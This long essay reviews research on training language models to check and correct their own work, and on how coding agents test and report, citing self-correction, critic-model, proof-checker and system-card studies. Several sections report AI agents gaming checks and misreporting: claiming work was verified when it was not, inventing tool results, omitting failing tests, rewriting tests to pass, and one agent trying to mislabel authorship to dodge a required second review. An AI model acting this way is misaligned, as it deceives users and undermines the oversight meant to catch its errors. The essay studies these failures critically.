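| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to verify also helped models check another model's work, although the gain was smaller for larger models. For the 7B model, training to solve problems helped almost as much as training to verify. This casts doubt, for larger models, on Chen and colleagues' conclusion that learning to solve does not teach a model to verify. The percentages also combine how often a model caught errors with how often it rejected correct solutions. If 62% of the solutions were correct, approving every one would match the smallest model's score.

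Another experiment tested whether the training helped models recover from mistakes in the middle of a solution. Chen and colleagues took reasoning traces for 1,545 problems and had GPT-4.1 rewrite them as unfinished solutions with mistakes inserted. Each model then continued these solutions and succeeded if it reached the right answer. The model trained to verify did significantly better than the original model, while the model trained to solve did only marginally better.

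General skill at maths probably doesn't explain the difference, because both kinds of training led to similar scores on ordinary problems. The 7B model averaged 38.4% across six sets of problems after training to verify and 38.9% after training to solve. It also used about a quarter as many tokens after training to verify, so it wasn't recovering from errors simply by rechecking everything. These results suggest that training can strengthen the ability Tsui found lacking when models continued from errors in their own turn.

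Adding the trained 1.5B model's verdicts to a majority vote over its own answers also raised accuracy on MATH-500 slightly, from 55.2% to 56.4%. The same procedure lowered accuracy from 54.2% to 53.0% for the version trained to solve problems.

The models had no answer key during these tests, so they had learned something that lasted after the feedback ended. But the test problems were the same kind as the training problems, with one correct answer that a program could check. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to other subjects or to models above 7 billion parameters.

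### Rewarding a better second attempt

A model that correctly identifies an error still has to fix it. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained models on a complete round of self-correction, in which the model answers a question, reads an instruction saying that there might be an error, and answers again. During training, they scored maths answers against an answer key and programs against test cases, but the model had access to neither at test time.

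Kumar and colleagues first trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to reproduce examples of successful corrections. Depending on the examples, the model either still changed many right answers to wrong ones or learned to change almost nothing. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed to teach correction. The model's first and second answers both improved, but the second was hardly better than the first, because a model can earn a full reward on its training problems by getting the first answer right and repeating it. The researchers call this "behavior collapse".

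Their method, SCoRe, prevents the collapse in two stages. In the first, the software rewards right second answers and penalises the model if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. The second answer then has to improve separately. In the second stage, the software rewards both answers and adds a bonus of α(*r*₂ − *r*₁), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α set to 2 for illustration, the rewards are:

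| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the two answers | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the bonus, correcting a wrong answer earns more than repeating a right one, and changing a right answer to a wrong one brings a large penalty. Adding the rewards in this way could encourage a model to give a wrong first answer on purpose so that it can correct it. The maths results show no sign of this, as first-answer accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

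The last two columns in the results below are shares of all the problems. Kumar and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash for MATH and Gemini 1.0 Pro for HumanEval.

| Test | Model | First answer | Second answer | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Original | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| MATH | After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval | Original | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
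| HumanEval | After SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

On MATH, a second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points after, an improvement of 15.6 points. Spoiling fewer right answers accounted for 14.4 of those points, and correcting more wrong ones for only 1.2. The model mainly learned when to leave its answer alone. This is useful, since false alarms cause much of the damage in untrained self-correction, but it is less than the 15.6-point improvement suggests.

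The programming result is better evidence that models can learn to correct errors. The share of programs corrected nearly doubled, and the share spoiled fell. The model was trained on MBPP problems and tested on HumanEval without seeing the test cases, so the skill carried over to new problems. However, HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the net gain of 12.2 points amounts to about 20 programs.

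Extra attempts alone don't explain SCoRe's gains. On maths, a majority vote over 32 separate answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Generating 16 answers and revising each once, which also produces 32 answers, raised it by 10.5.

Kumar and colleagues also found that learning to fix another model's errors may not help a model fix its own. One method trained Gemini on pairs of wrong and right programs, which raised its success at repairing faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model, from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the trained model revised its own HumanEval programs, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. The errors in a fixed set of examples differ from those the model makes after training, so SCoRe has the model practise on its own current mistakes.

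### Training on bugs that people inserted

A programmer usually needs to know what is wrong with the code as well as whether it is wrong, and a written explanation can't be marked with an answer key. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, dealt with this by paying contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in code review and checked that an existing model missed it in at least one of three attempts.

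The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A separate model learned to predict their rankings, and its predictions served as the reward for training CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. The contractors could reliably judge whether a critique had found the inserted bug, because they had put it there themselves, but they had to rely on their own opinion to judge any other complaint.

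CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than ChatGPT did, and both caught substantially more than human contractors. The contractors could run the code and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. On bugs that ChatGPT had made, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. These natural bugs were easier to catch than the inserted ones, since a person had already caught each one.

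CriticGPT also invented bugs, less often than ChatGPT but much more often than the human reviewers. McAleese and colleagues describe its rate of invented bugs and trivial complaints as still "quite high". Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT did alone. Critiques with more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones, so a developer has to balance the two. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced the system, acknowledges that invented bugs sometimes led the company's human trainers to make labelling mistakes.

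These results do not give a false-alarm rate for correct programs, because every program in the main tests contained a known bug. McAleese and colleagues came closer in another experiment, when they ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of them not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem seriously lowered the answer's quality. Second contractors who saw no critique rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The flags were informative, although most were not confirmed as serious problems, and some contractors may have agreed simply because the critique persuaded them.

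The source of the training verdicts also affected which errors CriticGPT reported. It often left out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. In a test with competition programming problems, contractors saw one program that passed its tests and one that failed, each with a critique from an early version of the critic. The critiques did not significantly help them choose the right program. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the bugs were too hard for a single critique to find, because getting a passing solution at all had taken many attempts.

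Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI reviewer and say that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The newer reviewer can read the whole code repository and run code, so its comments may rest on external feedback. These abilities helped GPT-5 find more critical issues with fewer false alarms even without training for code review, and that training improved the results further. OpenAI accepted missing some bugs to reduce false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time.

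This reviewer uses the same underlying model as Codex, OpenAI's code writer. When it commented on code written by Codex, the author then revised the code in 46% of cases, compared with 53% for human-written code. It also found a larger share of the known issues in human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues suggest the difference may come from the kinds of code involved. Errors shared by the writer and the reviewer could also produce it, and these figures can't separate the two explanations.

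### Stopping a checker from inventing faults

A checker can earn a reward for inventing an error if only its verdict is scored. Suppose a proof has a real gap in its third step, but the checker rejects it because of an imaginary error in the fifth. The verdict is correct and earns full marks, so training doesn't discourage the false explanation.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a proof checker and a proof writer together in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Mathematical experts scored an initial set of proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. The checker read a proof, listed its faults and predicted the score. Its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* was the expert's score and *s*′ the prediction. This reward penalised the checker for rejecting a sound proof, but not for misdescribing the faults in a flawed one.

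To fix this, the researchers added a second checker, which they call a meta-verifier. It reads the first checker's report and judges whether the faults listed there exist and justify the score. Experts again supplied the first verdicts, this time by grading a set of reports. The researchers then multiplied the first checker's reward by the second checker's grade. A report that rejects a flawed proof because of an imaginary error can now earn nothing, even though its verdict is correct.

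After this change, the average grade of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. The second checker gave those grades, and training had rewarded the first checker for earning high ones. The rise therefore shows that the training worked as designed, but grades from experts would be better evidence that the reported faults were real.

The proof writer had the familiar weakness. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in one reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws. They therefore trained it to do both tasks, with 76% of the reward for the proof and 24% for the assessment. If the second checker gives full marks to an assessment that matches the proof's score, the rewards are:

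| Proof | Writer's own assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | 1.00 |
| Sound | Fundamentally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fundamentally flawed | Fundamentally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fundamentally flawed | Sound | 0 |

The model always earns a higher reward for admitting a flaw in its proof than for denying it, and it earns the highest reward for writing a sound proof. Its best strategy is therefore to find and repair the flaws before finishing.

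As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, and labelling the proofs took the experts longer. In the last two rounds of training, the models supplied all the labels. The first checker analysed each proof many times, and the second checker reviewed every reported fault. If the second checker confirmed enough reports of a fault, the proof received the lowest score that those reports gave. If it confirmed none, the proof was labelled sound.

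Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks, but they give no figures. If every analysis misses the same gap in a proof, the procedure labels the proof sound and rewards the next version of the checker for approving it.

The competition results are more convincing because experts graded the final proofs. A single model wrote up to 64 candidate proofs at a time, checked each new one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. It fully solved 20 of 24 problems from three contests, including five of the six at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. For each solved problem, the proof had passed all 64 of the model's own checks. On the other four problems, the model typically identified the real faults in its proofs. This is good evidence that a trained model can judge its own work, though four problems are very few for estimating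 how often it detects a fault.

Shao and colleagues hope to use such models on open problems, which have no known solutions to compare with. Proofs suit this use because a reader who knows the mathematics can find a gap without an answer key. Checking a program, however, can require knowing what the user intended. For example, a reader can't tell from the code of `is_leap` whether the user wants the Gregorian calendar. A checker trained on complete problem statements hasn't been trained to recognize when it needs to ask.

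### Cheap checks of single steps

Ordinary software could also check each step as the model writes it. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer built such a system for symbolic mathematics (*Catch It Where It Happens*, 2026). They did not train a model, but they propose using the method in training, and their results give some idea of what that could achieve.

The system scans the model's reasoning for equations presented as true for all values of their variables. A computer algebra program then substitutes numbers into both sides and compares the results, which takes about 25 milliseconds. If the sides differ, the system deletes everything after the faulty line and adds a sentence that begins with "Wait" and gives the two unequal values. The model continues from there. Unlike Tsui's bare "Wait", the added sentence contains external feedback about where the error is.

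Three models attempted 2,700 problems five times each, with and without the checks:

| Model | Without checks | With checks | Answers interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% |

The checks made the answers only 6% to 7% longer. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points among answers in which the software found a faulty equation and hardly changed among the rest.

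When the models worked without interruptions, the software found a faulty equation in 22% to 72% of their wrong answers, depending on the model. Of the wrong answers with such an equation, 21% to 51% became right when the system intervened. The software also flagged equations in many answers that would have been right anyway. For Qwen3-30B, it flagged more than half of the answers, although fewer than 38% were wrong. Some of the equations flagged in right answers were probably real slips that the model later corrected by itself. Others may have been true only under the conditions of the problem, which the software doesn't read.

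The algebra program supplies a correct result for each equation without an answer key, so the method also works on problems that nobody has solved. However, the program checks only whether the equation holds. It would pass "1900 divided by 4 is 475" even in an argument that wrongly concludes 1900 was a leap year. The corrections also don't train the model, so the benefit ends when the program is switched off.

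Elimelech and colleagues suggest two kinds of training that might make the benefit larger or more lasting. Developers could train models to write more intermediate claims in a form that software can check, even when the answer doesn't require them. They could also train them on traces in which an interruption led to a successful repair. The first proposal would need a carefully designed reward. A model rewarded only for avoiding failed checks could score well by writing fewer equations, much as Kumar and colleagues' models scored well by repeating their first answer.

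## Coding agents in use: logs, trials and case reports

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. It continues step by step until it reports that the task is finished. In most of the experiments described so far, researchers decided when and how checks would happen. A coding agent in use makes those decisions itself, then reports to the user what it has checked. The software logs the agent's commands, so researchers can compare its report with what it ran.

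### How often agents write tests

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 logs of agents working on SWE-bench Verified, 500 SWE-bench problems that people had screened. All the agents used mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model a command line and one sentence of advice about testing: "Test edge cases to ensure your fix is robust." The model decides whether to write tests and when to run them.

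Six models attempted every problem with this prompt:

| Model | Problems on which it wrote a test file | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 hardly ever wrote a test file and still came within 2.6 points of the best score, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote one nearly every time and solved fewer problems. But the models differ in many other ways, so the table can't show what the tests contributed.

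Comparing runs of the same model is also inconclusive. Five of the six models wrote test files slightly more often on problems they solved than on problems they failed, with the largest gap for DeepSeek (92.3% of solved problems and 82.5% of failed ones). But agents that wrote test files ran them more on problems they failed, averaging 6.45 commands per problem compared with 4.82 on problems they solved. Difficulty probably explains this, since an agent whose fix doesn't work has a reason to keep testing.

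### Asking for tests and asking for none

Chen and colleagues then changed the prompt for four models, telling two to write at least one new test file per problem and the other two to write none.

| Model | Instruction | Solved before | Solved after | 95% interval for the change | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 points | +9.0% |
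| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 points | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 points | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 points | −32.9% |

None of the changes in the number of problems solved is statistically significant, but the experiment doesn't show that tests are useless to coding agents.

The researchers counted only Python files whose names marked them as tests. An agent could also run the project's existing tests, type a short check at the command line, or write a script called `check_fix.py`, and none of these would have counted. GPT-5.2's 2.4% is therefore not the share of patches that it tested. The existing tests may also be a better check than the agent's own, because people who knew what the project was for wrote their expected values.

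The intervals also do not rule out real losses, such as a drop of 6.4 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, which would be 32 of 500 problems. Both models that had to stop writing tests solved fewer problems, and Chen and colleagues warn that the results do not establish equal effectiveness.

On the 373 problems where DeepSeek stopped writing test files as instructed, 49 went from solved to unsolved and 28 went from unsolved to solved. Stopping may have done real harm, but part of the difference is probably chance. DeepSeek had written tests more often on problems it went on to solve, and some lucky successes would have become failures on any second attempt. On the problems where it wrote no test file either time, it solved eight more on the second attempt.

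Each agent attempted each problem only once per prompt. GPT-5.2's total stayed at 359, although 27 problems changed from failure to success and another 27 changed the other way. Some of these results would also have changed if the agent had tried again with the original prompt, but nobody measured how many. The clearest effect was on token use, as Kimi K2 Thinking used about half as many input tokens when it wrote no tests.

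### Printing a value instead of asserting one

In test files from the five models that wrote enough of them to compare, Chen and colleagues counted 44,196 statements that print a value from the running program and 8,796 assertions, a ratio of five to one. A line such as `print(is_leap(1900))` doesn't specify the right answer. If the function wrongly returns True, the line prints True, and the model has to notice the error.

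A printed value is external feedback, just as a test result is, but the model has to compare it with the expected value itself when it reads the output. With an assertion, the computer makes that comparison.

Printing a value instead of asserting it helps when the model's expectation is wrong. If the printed value is unexpected, the model can recheck both the code and its expectation, whereas a wrong assertion fails and may lead the model to break correct code. But a model that treats every fourth year as a leap year will accept an incorrect True, and no failed test will alert anyone else.

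A script that only prints values finishes normally whatever those values are, unless the code crashes. On average, about four in five commands that ran the agents' test files ended without an error code. This isn't a pass rate in the usual sense, because many of the statements in those files could not fail.

More than half of each model's assertions required one exact value, so they were correct only if the model had predicted that value correctly. Between 3.5% and 9.2% accepted a range or an approximate value, or checked that the code raised a particular error.

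### Test-driven development inside the loop

Birgitta Böckeler of Thoughtworks tried the full routine of test-driven development (TDD) in *TDD inside the agent loop*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a small, a medium and a larger program from scratch. Every run had to reach 80% test coverage, and some also had to follow TDD, one test at a time. Sonnet also judged from the transcripts how well the TDD runs had followed the method. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, then ranked the finished programs and their tests without information on how Sonnet had produced them.

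None of the runs followed TDD perfectly, even after Böckeler had worked on the prompt. The agent sometimes skipped the failing step or faked it. It also wrote more code than the current test needed, so the next test passed immediately.

Some of the tests were circular because they got the expected answer by running the code under test again, the same fault as in `is_leap(1900) == is_leap(1900)`. In one program that produced a financial report, the total row added employee counts to sums of money, and a test recorded the wrong total as the expected result. The error propagated from the code to the test even though the instructions were to write the tests first.

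Opus ranked a program written without TDD first in four of the five batches. The TDD runs used about 3 to 8.5 times as many tokens, but the difference in price was smaller because the count includes text that the agent reread from a cache at each step, at a lower price.

Some results favored TDD. On the small task, its test suites had slightly higher mutation scores (93.2% and 93.6%, compared with 89.6% and 92.3%) with about a third as many tests. On the other tasks, the scores were mixed or slightly lower.

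Böckeler asked Opus to look for an explanation in the transcripts. Opus pointed out that without TDD instructions, the agent planned the whole design before writing anything, while in the TDD runs the first test tended to determine the design. In those runs, the agent never implemented behaviour it had not thought to test.

She describes the trial as exploratory, and it is smaller than it looks because all three batches for the medium task compare TDD programs with the same two programs written without it. In total, the trial had only six programs without TDD and ten with it.

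The judge, Opus, was also inconsistent. In the first medium batch, it ranked one of the two reused programs above the other and reported no correctness bugs in it. In the third batch, it reversed the order and reported that certain special numbers crashed the program it had earlier ranked higher. The code had not changed, so Opus either missed a real crash in the first review or reported a false one in the second.

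Böckeler now lets the agent choose the order of its work and uses mutation testing to monitor the resulting tests. She has also tried a method called Approved Scenarios, in which a person confirms the program's behaviour in an example and the software saves it as the expected result. If the behaviour later changes, a person must approve it again. Someone outside the model therefore checks the expected values, a check that was never provided by the step in TDD where a test must first fail.

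### "Generated and verified" at 31% coverage

An agent's report can also mislead even when every statement in it is true. *SCATE* (Gu, Nashid and Mesbah, 2026) reproduces an exchange with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The user asked it to write tests for a Java component called DefaultParser that covered as much of the code as possible. The agent answered that the tests "have been generated and verified". When the user asked about coverage, it reported about 42% of lines and 31% of branches. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision in the code that the tests reach, so fully covering an `if` condition requires tests that make it true and tests that make it false.

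The user had asked for high test coverage. The agent reported that its tests ran successfully, and nothing in the exchange contradicts this, but passing tests don't show how much of the code was tested. The agent stopped without mentioning that it had left more than half of the code untested, though it gave the coverage figure as soon as someone asked.

Gu and colleagues call this habit of stopping early "lazy generation". To counter it, they add a separate program that measures coverage after each round and decides whether the agent should run another ordinary round, run one with extra analysis of the difficult parts, or stop. The program learns which action to choose by weighing past gains in coverage against the tokens used. With it, Gemini CLI achieved 32.3% higher line coverage and 30.9% higher branch coverage than it did alone. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, improved by about 6% on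 both measures.

The supervisor makes it unnecessary to rely on the agent's own report of coverage, but coverage is still a limited goal. The agent's instructions require all tests to pass and tell it to "repair or remove failed tests". A correct test that exposes a fault in DefaultParser will fail, and an agent following these instructions may delete it, leaving only regression tests.

### Checks that agents reported but had not run

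Developers now publish some examples of false reports in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 draws on 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version inside the company. These are the company's own figures, and it used Claude to find the problems and sort them into groups:

| Problem | Number of uses |
|---|---|
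| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 |
| Invented important details that it had never observed | 3 |

In one case, a user asked the model to rebuild a program that reports revenue. The model ran several checks on the program's structure and settings but never ran the program, although doing so was part of the task. It told the user the work was "verified end-to-end". The user immediately ran the program and got an error.

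Another user was looking for bugs in a system for storing passwords and other credentials. The model wrote that the system could confuse two stored items with the same name, so that one customer's request might use another's credentials. It had opened a test session to investigate this but done nothing in it. When the user asked for proof, the model looked up the session and found no recorded events.

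A model can also make a false report after running a real command and getting real output. While monitoring a new release, the model reported that no errors had appeared, but it had searched for only one type of error while 77,000 accumulated under other names. In another session, it described a code change as "verified by tonight's run" although it had altered the code after that run.

The 16 false reports make up 1.8% of the 886 uses. The share of verification claims that were false could be higher, because many of the uses may have contained no such claim. If the model claimed to have verified its work in 200 of them, 16 false claims would be 8%. Claude may also have missed some false reports when it searched the transcripts, and it was looking only for clear or embarrassing problems.

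There are similar reports about earlier models. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on the company's previous card, lists one case in which Claude invented a verification and another in which it falsely said it was looking after proposed code changes.

Anthropic also tested directly for invented results by giving models 500 requests to run code, read a file or use some other tool, without providing any tool. Mythos 5, the more capable model, avoided inventing a result in 87% of cases, compared with 95% for Opus 4.8. In the remaining cases, the model wrote as if the tool had run, which is a clear case of simulated verification. Models probably do better on ordinary requests, because Anthropic chose requests on which an older model, Opus 4.6, had invented results.

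A further test looked at how models report checks that were actually run and gave bad results. The company showed models unfinished coding sessions that contained failures, such as tests that did not pass, and asked for a summary of the work. Earlier Claude models left out the failures more than half the time. Opus 4.8 disclosed them most often, and Mythos 5 did so slightly less often than Opus 4.8 but more often than the rest. The sessions were again unusually likely to elicit misleading reports, since the original model had misled the user in each one.

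It is hard to say whether such reports are lies. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes false statements by agents in the AI Village, a long-running project in which 16 models had each worked for dozens to hundreds of hours. AI Digest saw many falsehoods that made the agents look good, but it saw no model write in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then do so.

A user can catch an unperformed check without determining intent. When a test runs, the surrounding software logs the command and its output. In the credentials case, the empty session was enough to show that the check had not been run. The user also has to confirm that the run used the final version of the code and that the command tested what the report claims.

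### Agents as code reviewers

Many programmers now also ask a second agent to review the code. OpenAI's own figures for its reviewer, described by Trębacz and colleagues, measure how often programmers revised their code after a comment. They don't give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, because a missed fault produces no comment to count and a programmer may change correct code in response to a mistaken comment. Measuring detection requires finding the missed faults another way, such as through later bug reports.

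The blog post *Verification-driven development* describes how a software developer called Doll has one model review another's code. The first model writes a program and its tests, and a person refines the tests and the program's interface. A separate model then criticises the code in a fresh context, using conventional analysis tools where possible. The first model decides which criticisms are accurate and acts on those. The loop ends when it judges 75% of the criticisms to be false. Doll produced a statistics package in a few hours this way, and the post's author, who had no part in the work, considers it a good solution.

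The fresh context and the analysis tools are sensible, but the stopping rule is weak because it measures the quality of the criticism rather than the code. A reviewer that reports mostly nonexistent faults would end the loop after one round, however many real faults remained. The model that wrote the code also decides which complaints are false, so self-attribution bias could lead it to dismiss valid ones. A third model in a fresh context could make that decision instead.

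Whether a review rule works also depends on who controls the records. In one of Anthropic's examples, company policy required two approvals for code written by an agent and one for code written by a person. Mythos 5 had saved a note to always record the human user as the author, and it tried to follow the note to avoid the second review. The policy worked in this case because a permission check stopped the agent from changing the author's name.

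### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

StrongDM, a security software company, relies more than most on checks by agents. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) sets out two rules for the company's AI team: people must not write the code or review it. McCarthy is the company's chief technology officer and one of the three engineers who founded the team.

StrongDM's AI team soon found ordinary tests inadequate, because an agent whose goal is to pass a narrow test can write a function that contains only `return true` or rewrite the test to match the code. The team replaced tests with "scenarios", which describe from start to finish how a customer would use the software. It often stores them outside the code, where the agents that write the software cannot read or edit them. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026), a software developer who visited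 the team in October 2025, compares this to hiring an outside team of testers.

The scenarios run against copies of services the software has to work with, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs. Coding agents built these copies from public documentation. According to Willison, the team checked the copies by requiring widely used client programs for the real services to work with them too. Those programs came from outside the team, so their success or failure is external feedback on how faithful the copies are. The copies let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour without overloading or damaging the real services.

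A language model then judges the results. The team measures "satisfaction", the share of all runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.

A coding agent can't tailor its code to the scenarios or edit them if it has no access to them. Konstantinou and colleagues used a similar separation when they kept the code away from the model that wrote the tests, and their results give some reason to expect that withholding the scenarios will help catch more faults.

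Hiding the scenario from the coder does not make the judge independent, because the two may still share a misreading, such as the one about the hotel stay. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the same kind of technology writes the software and decides whether it works, so the coder and the judge may miss the same fault. A person who writes or corrects the scenario could supply the missing rule, so the test depends heavily on how carefully people do that work.

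The satisfaction score is also hard to interpret without the judge's error rates. If the judge passes every good run but also half of the bad ones, a score of 95% means that 10% of the runs failed. An average can also hide serious failures. For software that controls access, one scenario where a dismissed employee keeps her password could matter more than a hundred where a page looks wrong.

McCarthy gives no figures for faults found after release and no comparison with the same agents working without hidden scenarios. Willison saw working demonstrations after three months. This is good evidence that the team can build software quickly, but not that the software is reliable. The method is also expensive, as the team suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer. Willison writes that the approach interests him far less if it adds $20,000 a month per engineer.

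The team could use its existing runs to measure much of what is missing. People who know what customers need could examine a random sample of the runs the judge approved and another of those it rejected. The team could then estimate the judge's detection and false-alarm rates from the errors in each sample and the number of runs in each group.
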